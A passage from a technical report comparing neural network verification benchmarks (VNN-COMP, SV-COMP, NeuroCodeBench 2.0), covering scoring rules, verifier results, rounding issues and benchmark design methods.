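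Manino and colleagues found a tenth wrong label themselves. In one Hopfield network, the output approaches 1 but does not reach it for every input, so the correct label was "unsafe".

Ten files out of 607 is a small share, but a wrong label reverses the scoring. In SV-COMP, a tool that finds a genuine counterexample in a program labelled "safe" loses 16 points, as if it had raised a false alarm. Publishing the files before the competition gave the tool developers a reason to look for such errors.

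### When tools disagree

VNN-COMP mostly has no expected verdicts, so when tools disagree, the one that reports a violation must prove it. Kaulen and colleagues explain that in 2025 the organizers took the input from that tool's counterexample file, ignored any output stated there, and ran the network on the input themselves with ONNX Runtime. If the result violated the property, "unsafe" was correct and every tool that had returned "safe" lost 150 points.

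However, a wrong "safe" costs nothing if no other tool finds a valid counterexample. It even earns the 10 points for a correct verdict.

In the 2025 evaluation, some counterexamples violated the property on one machine but not on another because rounding changed the output. The organizers therefore published two sets of results. In the official ranking, they accepted only exact violations. In the alternative, they also accepted counterexamples that missed by no more than 0.000001. The table shows the results for the regular track, where "errors" also include missing counterexamples.

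| Tool | Errors, exact | Errors, with tolerance | Score, exact | Score, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1566.9 | 1600.0 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 1430.2 | 1360.1 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 1228.4 | 1218.5 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 987.2 | 954.6 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 796.4 | 697.3 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 740.3 | 740.8 |
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 593.3 | 529.0 |

The total number of errors rose from 62 to 495. Each tool lost exactly as many correct "safe" verdicts as it gained errors, so all 433 additional errors were "safe" verdicts previously counted as correct. NNV and nnenum swapped fifth and sixth place, and the other positions stayed the same.

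SobolBox accounts for 382 of the additional errors. Since its "safe" verdicts are not proofs, the exact rule may have made it look more reliable than it is. Yet its score fell by only 64 points. Apparently a tool's score on a single benchmark can't drop below zero, which would limit the penalty for making many errors on it. The 2026 results fit this explanation, since the verifier Agate made 955 errors and still finished with a total of exactly 0. Agate's developer attributes its poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples, so an "error" in these tables doesn't always mean the verdict was wrong.

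### The 2026 rules

Ladner and colleagues explain that the organizers did not simply adopt the tolerance because relaxing the constraints changes the problem. A property can be true as stated but false when relaxed, so a tool with a valid proof of the original property would lose points because of a counterexample to the relaxed one.

The new rules treat inputs and outputs differently. The input must meet the precondition exactly. The organizers then run the network with fixed versions of ONNX Runtime and Python. Suppose a violation means y ≥ 1:

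| Output in the organizers' run | Treatment of "unsafe" | Effect on tools that returned "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00002 | correct | wrong, −150 points |
| 0.99995 (within 0.0001) | correct with tolerance | none |
| 0.9 | wrong, −150 points | none |

The rules are ambiguous about the points for the middle row. Under one sentence, only exact counterexamples earn the regular score, but under another, the middle row also earns full points.

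This protects a correct proof from a counterexample that almost works. But in the middle row, "safe" and "unsafe" can both avoid a penalty on the same instance, so the competition doesn't decide which is correct. The organizers call the rule a compromise and acknowledge that no check of this kind can be independent of the implementation. The reference environment isn't fully uniform either. Each counterexample runs on the processor of the machine type its team selected, so two teams could submit the same borderline input and get different results.

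The organizers have not yet used the answers that some benchmarks contain. VNN-COMP includes SoundnessBench and a set of SAT networks with known verdicts, but the 2025 and 2026 reports list using known answers as an idea for the future. Under the current rules, if every tool returned "safe" on an instance with a hidden counterexample, each would earn 10 points.

### Proofs that another program can check

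A tool could also supply evidence for "safe", in the form of a proof that a separate program checks. Take the function h(x) = x − ReLU(2x − 1) from the SAT networks, and the claim that h(x) ≤ 0.5 for every x between 0 and 1. A proof could consist of two cases:

1. If x ≤ 0.5, the ReLU term is 0, so h(x) = x ≤ 0.5.
2. If x ≥ 0.5, the ReLU term is 2x − 1, so h(x) = 1 − x ≤ 0.5.

The checker confirms that the cases cover the whole interval and that each inequality follows, regardless of how the verifier found them. A branch-and-bound verifier already divides a problem this way, though a large network may need an enormous number of cases. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is easier to trust, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors of its own.

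Both VNN-COMP reports describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal and cite research on producing them, including work by the NeuralSAT team. With checked proofs, a benchmark builder would no longer have to take "safe" verdicts on trust, but instances that no tool can solve would still lack an answer. For a code-level benchmark, the proof would also have to follow the program's own arithmetic.

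SV-COMP already penalizes verdicts that lack a valid proof, and it uses other software verifiers to check the proofs. For neural network code, Manino and colleagues instead compared every verdict with their own expected answers, because the checking tools could make the same kinds of mistake as the tools under test.

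## What do current verifiers achieve on these benchmarks?

Software verifiers can prove or refute many properties of a single layer's code, but very few properties of a complete network's code. Neural network verifiers now solve most of the problems in VNN-COMP, including several from industry, although most of these verifiers do not model the arithmetic of the deployed program.

### Eight software verifiers on NeuroCodeBench 2.0

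Manino and colleagues ran eight software verifiers on all 912 programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0. Each run had 900 seconds of processor time, 15 GB of memory and four cores. They kept the tools' SV-COMP 2024 versions and settings to find out what an expert user could achieve without the developers' help.

In the table, a false alarm is an "unsafe" verdict on a safe program. The last column shows the verdicts' score under SV-COMP's point system, without the competition's checks on proofs.

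| Verifier | Correct | Wrong "safe" | False alarms | Inconclusive | SV-COMP points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 0 | 121 | 420 | −1,499 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 | 0 | 750 | 238 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 0 | 82 | 715 | −1,153 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 | 0 | 853 | −247 |
| CPAchecker | 37 | 0 | 0 | 875 | 55 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 0 | 12 | 864 | −147 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 | 0 | 898 | 26 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 | 0 | 903 | 15 |

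On average, a tool was correct on 11% of the programs, wrong on 3% and inconclusive on the rest. CBMC gave more than twice as many correct verdicts as any other tool but would have the lowest score, because one false alarm cancels the points from 16 correct counterexamples.

Of the 225 wrong verdicts, 215 were false alarms. These waste an engineer's time, but the engineer can detect them by replaying the reported input if the tool provides one, as CBMC does and Pinaka does not. The other 10 were wrong "safe" verdicts, which are more dangerous. All 10 came from PeSCo on SAT ReLU networks. The other seven tools made no such errors, but they returned only 231 "safe" verdicts between them.

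The study's five authors all help develop ESBMC, which has the best record of the eight verifiers. They say they treated it as an external tool and did not change it for the study. They also published the programs and results, so other researchers can repeat the runs.

### Why the tools give wrong answers or none

Many false alarms come from mathematical functions. CBMC has no definition of how a function such as tanh computes its result, so it usually lets the function return any number, or at best any number in a reasonable range. If a program asserts that tanh never decreases, a tool that does this could assign 0.9 to tanh(1) and 0.1 to tanh(2), then report a violation that no real library would produce.

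CBMC also raised 24 false alarms on the SAT ReLU networks, which don't call these functions. When the researchers ran such programs on the inputs CBMC had reported, the outputs satisfied the property.

Many inconclusive verdicts have little to do with difficulty. 2LS gives up if the program contains any function from a list of mathematical functions. CPAchecker stops with an error at `tanhf`, and also at `memset`, a standard function that fills a block of memory. The error message names the setting that would enable `memset`, but the researchers had decided to keep the developers' settings. Almost a third of all inconclusive verdicts arrived within seconds, so a longer time limit would not have changed them.

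Nearly all the wrong verdicts also arrived in the first few seconds, whereas the correct ones were spread more evenly over the 15 minutes.

### From single layers to complete networks

The next table gives the average share of correct and wrong verdicts across the eight tools, followed by the number of programs that CBMC and ESBMC solved correctly.

| Category | Programs | Correct | Wrong | CBMC | ESBMC |
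|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single layers | 86 | 42% | 4% | 69 | 72 |
| Activation functions | 57 | 25% | 16% | 23 | 27 |
| Mathematical functions | 58 | 16% | 14% | 22 | 25 |
| Lipschitz-bounded networks | 108 | 9.8% | 0% | 55 | 16 |
| SAT ReLU networks | 96 | 7.6% | 4.4% | 41 | 16 |
| Polynomial approximation | 96 | 6.6% | 0% | 45 | 6 |
| Hopfield networks | 80 | 5.9% | 3.8% | 36 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 296 | 3% | 0% | 80 | 0 |
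| Probability density | 35 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The tools did better on layers than on single functions, even though layers are larger, because only 44% of the layer programs call the maths library. That share is 77% for activation functions and 100% for mathematical functions.

The last two categories, which come from VNN-COMP, matter most to industry. CBMC solved 80 of their 331 programs, and the other seven tools solved none. Yet the networks have only 64 to 512 neurons, and neural network verifiers had already returned verdicts on the original versions.

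#### Where scaling breaks

CBMC and ESBMC are bounded model checkers, which work in two stages:

1. The tool follows the program symbolically, unrolls its loops and translates every operation into one large logical formula. The formula has a solution if some permitted input leads to `reach_error`.
2. A solver searches for a solution. If it finds one, the program is unsafe. If it proves that none exists, the program is safe, provided the tool unrolled every loop completely.

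To follow rounding exactly, the solver typically represents each floating-point multiplication as a circuit of thousands of logic gates. A layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others needs 4,096 multiplications, so the formula can reach millions of gates. A neural network verifier can instead bound a neuron's output with a few arithmetic operations per weight, and a GPU performs many of these at once.

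Manino and colleagues used ESBMC to locate the limit, since it had the most correct verdicts among the tools that made no errors. A SAT ReLU network for v variables and c clauses has

(2v + c)(v + 3) + 2

parameters, meaning weights and constants. ESBMC solved all 12 instances with five variables, which have 122 to 322 parameters. It solved four of the 12 with eight variables (266 to 706 parameters) and nothing larger. The largest network in this category has 144 variables, 864 clauses and 169,346 parameters. Safe instances, which require a proof, were the first to time out.

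ESBMC's memory use rose with network size up to about 6,000 parameters, then fell sharply. The researchers believe that on larger networks the tool times out during its first stage, which usually needs less memory than solving. If so, a faster solver alone would not help with these networks.

ESBMC was similarly limited in the other categories. It solved 16 of the 108 Lipschitz-bounded instances. Ten of these involve the narrowest networks, which have 69 to 77 parameters, and the six that involve wider networks are all unsafe. For polynomial approximation, ESBMC solved the six simplest of 96 instances. Brute force had settled all 96, so it is the better method for networks with a single input.

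### Do bundled maths libraries help?

Manino and colleagues repeated the whole experiment with the code of MUSL and CORE-MATH, so that the tools no longer relied on assumptions about what the mathematical functions return. Each cell in the table gives the number of correct and wrong verdicts on the 912 programs, 180 of which call the maths library.

| Verifier | No library code | MUSL | CORE-MATH |
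|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 / 121 | 354 / 25 | 375 / 69 |
| ESBMC | 162 / 0 | 147 / 3 | 131 / 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 / 82 | 123 / 5 | 112 / 24 |
| PeSCo | 49 / 10 | 46 / 45 | 48 / 10 |
| CPAchecker | 37 / 0 | 46 / 17 | 39 / 0 |

CBMC and Pinaka benefited most from MUSL. With it, CBMC raised 96 fewer false alarms and lost only 17 correct verdicts. Most of its 25 remaining false alarms were probably the ones on SAT ReLU networks, which the library code doesn't affect.

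ESBMC already uses parts of MUSL internally, so the bundled code mainly gave it more to analyse. ESBMC also produced three false alarms, which the researchers confirmed by running the programs.

CPAchecker and PeSCo solved more of the programs that call the maths library when MUSL was bundled with them, but most of their verdicts on those programs were wrong. Bundling CORE-MATH did not increase their errors. Some of the apparent false alarms with MUSL could be correct for the bundled program, because the expected verdicts assume correctly rounded functions and MUSL does not always provide them. This difference in rounding does not so easily explain PeSCo's wrong "safe" verdicts, which rose from 10 to 27.

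The three remaining tools did worse. UAutomizer and DIVINE returned no definitive verdict on any program with either library, even when the program never called the added functions. The same happened to 2LS with MUSL. An engineer who uses CBMC should therefore probably bundle a library, but the results don't support recommending it for every tool.

### How the benchmark changed the tools

SV-COMP gives developers a good opportunity to react to a new benchmark before the final evaluation. Beyer and Strejček explain that the organizers run the tools repeatedly during a training phase and share the results, so developers can fix their tools or challenge a faulty task.

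In 2023, Manino and colleagues ran the first version of NeuroCodeBench and found many wrong verdicts. The official SV-COMP results for 2024 contained far fewer. Tool developers informally told Manino and colleagues that they had fixed many of the errors in response to the benchmark. These fixes may not carry over to other networks, because the developers could see the programs before the evaluation.

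The history of ESBMC provides more detailed evidence. The researchers ran the versions from nine editions of SV-COMP on the 912 programs of NeuroCodeBench 2.0:

| SV-COMP edition | Correct | Wrong "safe" | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 110 | 10 | 73 |
| 2019 | 170 | 34 | 89 |
| 2020 | 166 | 34 | 89 |
| 2021 | 211 | 34 | 81 |
| 2022 | 421 | 234 | 81 |
| 2023 | 436 | 210 | 85 |
| 2024 | 162 | 0 | 0 |
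| 2025 | 231 | 10 | 0 |
| 2026 | 114 | 0 | 0 |

The 2023 version has the most correct verdicts, but it also declared 210 of the 462 unsafe programs safe. It would have scored very well on a benchmark made up mostly of safe programs. The errors came from a faulty implementation of k-induction, a method for proving that a loop is safe however often it repeats. The tool shows that the property holds for the first k steps, and then that any k safe steps in a row lead to another safe one. The developers discovered the fault only after the release of NeuroCodeBench 1.0.

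The 2023 version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts, and the 2024 version gave none. Correct verdicts rose from 162 in 2024 to 231 in 2025, but the 2025 version also gave ten wrong "safe" verdicts. The 2026 version gave no wrong "safe" verdicts, but only 114 correct ones. The paper's abstract describes progress over the years as "non-monotonic but constant". That description fits the errors, but the 2026 version solves only four more programs than the 2018 version.

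NeuroCodeBench 2.0 joined SV-COMP for the 2026 edition. Some tools improved again, but the effect was smaller than in 2024.

A tool's overall rank in SV-COMP is a poor guide to how it handles neural network code. According to SV-COMP (2026), CPAchecker won the large category that includes these programs, ahead of ESBMC-kind and Symbiotic, but most tasks in that category do not involve neural networks. The 2024 version of CPAchecker solved only 37 of the 912 neural network programs.

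### Neural network verifiers in VNN-COMP 2026

Verifiers do much better at the model level. The table uses figures from Ladner and colleagues for the regular track, which has 24 benchmarks worth up to 100 points each. "Errors" include missing counterexamples. SuperSimple is Konstantin Kaulen's deliberately simple verifier.

| Place | Tool | Score | Solved, of 3,373 | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
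| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| 5 | NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the instances, and its only error was on SoundnessBench, the benchmark with hidden counterexamples. SuperSimple solved 46%, so nearly half of the instances need no sophisticated method.

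Several benchmarks with an industrial background no longer separate the best tools:

- **Remaining useful life (Collins Aerospace):** seven tools solved all 62 instances.
- **ACAS Xu:** three tools solved all 186.
- **NN4Sys, the VNN-COMP version of NN4SysBench:** α,β-CROWN solved all 194 and Vibecheck 184.
- **Power grids (ml4acopf):** α,β-CROWN solved 68 of 69 and Vibecheck 66. NeuralSAT was third with 48.

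Verifiers can sometimes handle large networks. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million weights. Some of these properties allow only a single pixel to change. Four tools solved all six instances of the second Collins benchmark, but they did so by finding counterexamples, so these results don't show that any tool can prove a property of that network.

Other benchmarks remain difficult. α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances that Kaulen built from image classifiers trained for robustness.

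The vision transformer results are harder to interpret. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, returned "safe" on all 200 instances and received 100 points, while α,β-CROWN did so on 123 and received 61.5. ACT may use a method that works particularly well on these networks, but the competition results cannot confirm that all 200 verdicts are correct, because the benchmark excludes most images with known counterexamples.

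### Why the two sets of results aren't directly comparable

The closest match between the two studies is a set of SAT ReLU networks in VNN-COMP, which Manino also designed. Both sets consist of logical formulas translated into networks in the same way, but the formulas and sizes differ.

| | NeuroCodeBench 2.0 | VNN-COMP 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instances | 96 | 100 |
| Variables | 5–144 | 2–100 |
| Largest network | about 170,000 parameters | about 35,000 parameters |
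| What the tool reads | C code | ONNX file |
| Time limit | 900 seconds of processor time | about 100 seconds |
| Hardware of the best tools | 4 cores, 15 GB of memory | 32 virtual cores, 128 GB of memory and a GPU |
| Most correct verdicts | CBMC: 41, with 24 wrong | four tools: 100, with none wrong |

The larger networks alone do not explain the gap. ESBMC failed on most instances with eight variables, whereas four neural network verifiers solved every instance with up to 100. Rounding does not change the answers on these networks, but a software verifier has to establish this, while a tool that assumes real numbers ignores rounding.

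The two kinds of tool therefore check different things. Even PyRAT may not be an exception, because its developers claim floating-point soundness only on ordinary processors, yet they chose a machine with a GPU for the 2026 competition. Kaulen and colleagues list it on a machine without a GPU in 2025.

The tools were also tuned to different degrees. VNN-COMP teams choose their own parameters, and the developers of NNV say they tailor their approach to each benchmark. Ladner and colleagues list reducing this tuning as an idea for future competitions. Manino and colleagues ran general-purpose tools with settings intended for all kinds of C programs. A team that configured CBMC specifically for neural networks might do better.

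Finally, VNN-COMP scores tools relative to each other, so a tool can score 100 without solving every instance. α,β-CROWN did so on the robustness-trained classifiers, where it solved 63% and the other tools solved less. NeuroCodeBench compares every verdict with an expected answer, so its percentages measure correctness more directly, although the "safe" labels on the converted networks are uncertain.

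### Could AI-written proofs remove the size limit?

A software verifier searches for a proof automatically, but the search takes too long on large networks. A language model can write the proof instead, and a much simpler program can check it.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases, Claude had to patch bugs first. For comparison, formally verifying the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years. One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

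Similar proofs should be feasible for the memory safety of neural network code. Array accesses in a typical layer don't depend on the values of the weights, so the proof is no longer for a million weights than for a hundred. The size limit in the NeuroCodeBench study therefore probably comes more from the verification method than from the difficulty of proving memory safety.

Properties of the outputs are harder to prove, because they depend on the exact weights. There is usually no short reason why a trained network labels every image in a region correctly, so a proof has to calculate with all the weights and may need many cases. A language model could write a program that generates such a proof, but the proof might still be enormous.

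Proof assistants are programs in which people write and check formal proofs. Daggitt (2026) warns in a talk that merely writing down a network may crash one, because even small networks have tens of millions of parameters and PyTorch has more than 3,500 types of operator. Size is less of an obstacle for the embedded networks in MLPerf Tiny or the bearing predictor, which have tens or hundreds of thousands of parameters.

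Another approach is to let a neural network verifier find the proof and have a separate program check it. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues developed a checker for proofs from the verifier Marabou, based on the Farkas lemma. By this lemma, if a set of linear inequalities has no solution, suitable multiples of them add up to an obvious contradiction. For example, x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −2 add up to 0 ≤ −1. Checking the multiples takes only arithmetic, even when finding them took a long search.

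Such a proof still covers only the mathematical function. To extend it to the code, an engineer or a language model would also have to bound the program's rounding error, as Murray's certifier does for fairly simple classifiers.

AI is also speeding up verifier development. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used the coding tool Claude Code to create Vibecheck, the runner-up in VNN-COMP 2026, in two months. Manino and colleagues want to adapt the methods of neural network verifiers, such as branch and bound, to floating-point code. Vibecheck's result suggests that a small team could now build a tool that does this fairly quickly. However, Vibecheck mostly used known methods, and bounding every rounding error in a large network without making the bounds too loose is still a research problem.

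## Real applications or standard suites: what does each gain and lose?

No benchmark resembles industrial practice in every respect. It is easier to judge how representative one is by looking at seven parts separately:

| Part | What to check |
|---|---|
| Task | whether a company needs a network for this job |
| Architecture and size | whether the layers and the number of weights match a deployed network |
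| Operators | whether the original operations are still there or simpler ones have replaced them |
| Number format | whether the benchmark uses the numbers the product computes with |
| Toolchain and hardware | whether the converter, compiler, libraries and processor are fixed |
| Properties | whether each property and its input range follow from a requirement |
| Spread of difficulty | whether the instances range from easy to very hard, as an engineer's problems do |

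A benchmark can be representative in one respect but not in another. CERN's controller is tiny but comes with its original code, while the second Collins network is large but has no stated task.

### What the VNN-COMP benchmarks represent

The overview table that Kaulen and colleagues give for 2025 lists 25 benchmarks, which makes it possible to count.

Only two benchmarks are known to come from a company, Collins Aerospace, though the 2025 report names no proposer for three others (ACAS Xu, CCTSDB and the malware benchmark). At least 13 come from people who also develop a neural network verifier, including seven from the α,β-CROWN team and its partners. Problems that developers choose may not represent any broad or important group of problems, a risk that Xu, Shriver and colleagues (2020) call selection bias in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*.

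How many benchmarks use a real task depends on where one draws the line:

| Kind of task | Number | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| A job that a product or service could need | 9 | collision avoidance (ACAS Xu), remaining useful life, computer systems (NN4Sys), power grids (ml4acopf), aircraft taxiing (LinearizeNN), chatbot safety (safeNLP), malware detection, traffic signs, indoor robots (MetaRoom) |
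| A simplified version of such a job | 4 | object detection (YOLO), images of a vehicle ahead (cGAN), two sets of small control problems |
| Standard research images | 6 | ViT, VGGNet16, CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, Dist Shift, CORA |
| Built to test verifiers | 4 | SoundnessBench, SAT ReLU, ReluSplitter, TLL Verify Bench |
| Not stated | 2 | the second Collins benchmark, CCTSDB |

The answer is therefore between 9 and 15. Some of these are judgement calls. The YOLO network, for example, detects objects, as many products do, but its builders replaced its main part with a much smaller one.

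A benchmark based on a real task doesn't necessarily check a useful property. MetaRoom checks whether a robot still recognizes an object when its camera moves slightly, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. Any real robot shakes its camera more than that. Nine of the 25 benchmarks check only whether changes to an image alter what the network recognizes in it.

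Only one benchmark, on traffic signs, uses low-precision numbers. Its three networks restrict weights or intermediate values to −1 and 1, although two also contain some real-valued parameters. No benchmark description mentions 8-bit integers, the most common format in the first round of MLPerf Tiny.

None of the 25 benchmarks specifies a particular implementation, because all of them supply networks as ONNX files. The 2026 competition came a little closer to doing so. Ladner and colleagues checked counterexamples with one fixed program, but a tool's "safe" verdict did not have to hold for that program.

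VNN-COMP's stated goal is to compare the scalability and speed of verification methods, so these counts are not a failure. But they do mean that we can learn little about implementations from a high VNN-COMP score.

### What each route does best

The best reason to start from a real application is that someone can explain what a violation means. The engineers behind ACAS Xu could judge some counterexamples acceptable and plan to retrain a network because of another, but nobody can make that judgement about a keyword spotter that isn't part of a product. The application also supplies the input range, which determines how much a proof covers.

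The best argument for an industry-standard suite is that many companies already run its networks. MLPerf Tiny also publishes the weights, reference code, compiler toolchain and circuit board, so outsiders can rebuild the program. A result about that program is relevant to every company that starts from the same code.

| | Real application | Industry-standard suite |
|---|---|---|
| Task | one organization's problem | common tasks with no product around them |
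| Architecture and size | often a surrogate or a simplified network | the published network itself |
| Operators | often reduced to what the tools can read | those that companies run |
| Number format | seldom public | 32-bit floats and 8-bit integers |
| Toolchain and hardware | known to the company, rarely public | public for the reference version |
| Properties | can come from requirements | the builder has to invent most of them |
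| Spread of difficulty | depends on the application | depends on a few networks and the builder's properties |
| Access | needs the owner's permission | mostly open |
| Reproducibility | others can rerun the files but seldom retrain the network | others can also retrain the network |
| Cost | time from safety, control and verification specialists | mainly conversion and writing properties |
| Ageing | the files stay the same while tools improve | companies add new tasks as their products change |
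| Risk of tuning | high if there are few networks | high for the same reason, but new inputs are easy to draw |

For a benchmark of implementations, real applications are a better source of tasks and properties, while standard suites are a better source of number formats and toolchains. An application whose owner publishes the deployed code and the requirements would be better than either. CERN's controller is the nearest public example, though CERN had not deployed it.

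### Does variety change the results?

Xu and colleagues argue that a good benchmark should be diverse in structure and difficulty, represent the ways people use verifiers, and evolve as the tools improve. They wrote GDVB, which generates variants of a single verification problem.

They first looked for features that affect verifiers. Two are the size and location of the property's input region. The other seven concern the network: the number of neurons, layers and inputs, the types of layer, the activation function, the range of each input, and the learned weights. In one trial, they spread 16, 64 or 256 neurons over four layers, trained each network ten times on handwritten digits and checked 100 robustness properties.

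Changing the number of inputs altered how often the verifier BaB reached a verdict, but not how often Reluplex did. A larger input region changed Reluplex's running time but not that of a third tool, Neurify. A benchmark that varies only one feature can therefore favour a tool by accident.

Testing every combination would be too expensive. Nine features with three values each have 3⁹ = 19,683 combinations. GDVB instead uses a *covering array*, a short list of combinations in which every pair of values appears at least once. With three features and two values each, four of the eight combinations are enough:

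| Layers | Neurons | Input region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | small |
| 2 | 1,000 | large |
| 8 | 100 | large |
| 8 | 1,000 | small |

For nine features with three values each, 27 combinations suffice. But a tool may have trouble only with a particular combination of three values, which such a list can miss.

GDVB generates benchmarks by changing a network's architecture and training the new network to imitate the original. Xu and colleagues' claim that starting from a real use case guarantees that the benchmark represents it seems too strong, because the variants have different weights and possibly different layers from any network a company runs. The variants are better evidence of which features make a verification tool slow than of how the tool would perform on a company's own network.

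König (2025), in *Automated machine learning for neural network verification*, tested the effect of variety on a larger scale. He collected 79 image classifiers from the verification literature, 41 for handwritten digits (MNIST) and 38 for small photographs (CIFAR-10), and checked local robustness around 100 images for each. Eight verifiers ran with their default settings and an hour per instance. The main experiments took about 16 years of CPU time and one year of GPU time. The table shows how many instances each tool solved on the networks that use ReLU without max pooling, with the same permitted change to every image:

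| Verifier | Hardware | MNIST, of 2,500 | CIFAR-10, of 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriNet | CPU | 1,799 | 841 |
| nnenum | CPU | 1,754 | 76 |
| Marabou | CPU | 1,001 | 400 |
| Neurify | CPU | 871 | 915 |
| BaB | CPU | 358 | 307 |
| α,β-CROWN | GPU | 2,247 | 1,828 |
| MN-BaB | GPU | 2,103 | 1,639 |
| BaDNB | GPU | 1,188 | 2,332 |

No verifier is best on every kind of problem. BaDNB ranks last among the GPU tools on digits but first on photographs. Among the CPU tools, only Neurify could solve 119 of the photograph instances. Running Neurify and VeriNet for half an hour each solved 963 photograph instances, more than either solved alone in a full hour.

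König also reanalysed VNN-COMP 2022, where α,β-CROWN was clearly ahead of the other GPU tools. He thinks the difference is most likely due to the number and diversity of networks, since the competition had only 17 networks for this kind of problem. Tuning is another plausible cause, because the competitors adapted their tools to the benchmarks and König deliberately did not.

Part of the variation is unrelated to verification methods. On the photographs, every CPU tool stopped with a miscellaneous error on at least 1,400 of the 2,500 instances, often because it could not process the network's structure. The study also used older versions of the tools. It is therefore better evidence for using many different networks than for how today's verifiers compare. Its networks represent research rather than industry, because König took them from earlier papers and public repositories.

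### Adjusting the difficulty

Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen built ReluSplitter because they considered many existing instances too easy or too hard for evaluating modern verifiers. On the CORA benchmark of image classifiers, for example, the deliberately simple verifier SuperSimple solved 147 of 180 instances in 2026, and the two best tools solved 152 each. Most instances were too easy to separate these tools, and 28 were too hard for either of the best two.

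ReluSplitter makes instances harder to verify by turning stable neurons into unstable ones. Let z be the weighted sum to which a neuron applies ReLU. If z is never negative for any permitted input, the neuron returns z, and if z is never positive, it returns 0. In both cases the neuron is *stable*, and a verifier can replace it with a linear formula. If z can have either sign, the neuron is *unstable*, and the verifier may have to examine each sign separately.

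According to *Learning to Split* (2025), a network with N ReLU neurons can have up to 2ᴺ combinations of cases. The number of unstable neurons therefore matters more than the total. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) gives the example of a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them unstable, which is probably much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all unstable.

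A simple identity shows how to destabilize a neuron. Suppose z always lies between 0.1 and 3, so the neuron is stable and returns z. The same value equals

ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) + 2.

Both new neurons are unstable, because z − 2 can be negative or positive. The function is the same, so the correct verdict is too.

But this is only true over the real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the new formula turns an input of z = 0.1 into about 0.10000002, because 2 − z is rounded. Anyone who converts such a network to C has to check the expected verdict again, at least for properties with a very small margin.

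Konstantin Kaulen took a different approach for his benchmark of robustness-trained classifiers. He grouped the candidate properties by how long α,β-CROWN took on them, then drew from each of the six networks:

- two properties that took up to 10 seconds
- two that took 10 to 100 seconds
- three that took 100 to 1,000 seconds
- three that α,β-CROWN had not solved after 1,000 seconds

This guarantees a spread of difficulty, but only as measured by one tool. A property that is hard for α,β-CROWN may be easy for a verifier that works differently.

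### The case for synthetic instances

The builder of a synthetic instance knows its correct verdict and can control its difficulty, but the instance resembles neither an application nor a suite. Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* that making existing benchmarks harder, as ReluSplitter does, leaves the builder dependent on the original verdicts and varies only one source of difficulty. Their generator, VeriStress-GT, produces provably robust networks. It complements SoundnessBench, whose hidden counterexamples make instances provably unsafe.

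One of its constructions uses pairs of neurons that compute the same weighted sum s but add different constants, b and c, with b greater than c. The score for the correct label is a positive constant plus the average of the differences

ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c).

Every difference is zero or more, so the score is always positive. All the other labels score 0, so the network always outputs the correct one.

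A person can see this easily, but a tool that analyzes each neuron separately cannot. Let s lie between −1 and 1, with b = 0.5, c = 0 and a positive constant of 0.1. The first ReLU returns a value between 0 and 1.5, and the second a value between 0 and 1. A tool that treats the two outputs as independent must allow for a difference of 0 − 1 = −1, so it calculates a lowest possible score of −0.9, when the true minimum is 0.1.

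The construction also suits code-level benchmarks, because rounding doesn't change its verdict. In a typical C loop, the two sums start from their constants, b and c, and add the same products in the same order. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so after every step the sum that started from b is at least as large as the one that started from c. As long as nothing overflows, each difference stays at zero or above.

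Troxell and colleagues tested five leading verifiers and found an implementation bug and several problems with numerical tolerances. A company can use such findings even if it would never build the networks tested, because a bug can also affect its own network. High scores on synthetic instances are much less informative, because a developer could add a rule that recognizes paired neurons and improve the tool only on this benchmark.

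### Tuning and ageing

Public instances let developers find bugs, but they also let developers tune their tools to those instances. In VNN-COMP 2025, teams chose their parameters before the organizers published the final test sets, which makes it harder to tune a tool to individual images or test points. Teams can still tune to the networks, many of which return every year.

Drawing new inputs with a random seed, as the Collins benchmark allows, has the same limit. New networks would be a stronger test. They are easy to produce for synthetic benchmarks, but suites require retraining and applications require the company's help. A benchmark's organizers can also require one configuration for all instances. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool already works this way.

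Replacing instances also keeps a suite from becoming outdated as quickly, but makes it harder to compare results between years. Ladner and colleagues suggest designing some scored benchmarks to track progress from year to year. A sensible compromise is to keep part of the suite fixed for this purpose and renew the rest.

### A worked example: 200 programs

Suppose a builder wants a code-level suite of 200 programs to test eight software verifiers, each with SV-COMP's limit of 900 seconds of processor time per program. The ceiling is

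8 × 200 × 900 s = 1,440,000 s = 400 hours

of processor time, or 12.5 hours on a fully used 32-core machine. The same calculation for all 912 programs in NeuroCodeBench 2.0 gives 1,824 hours.

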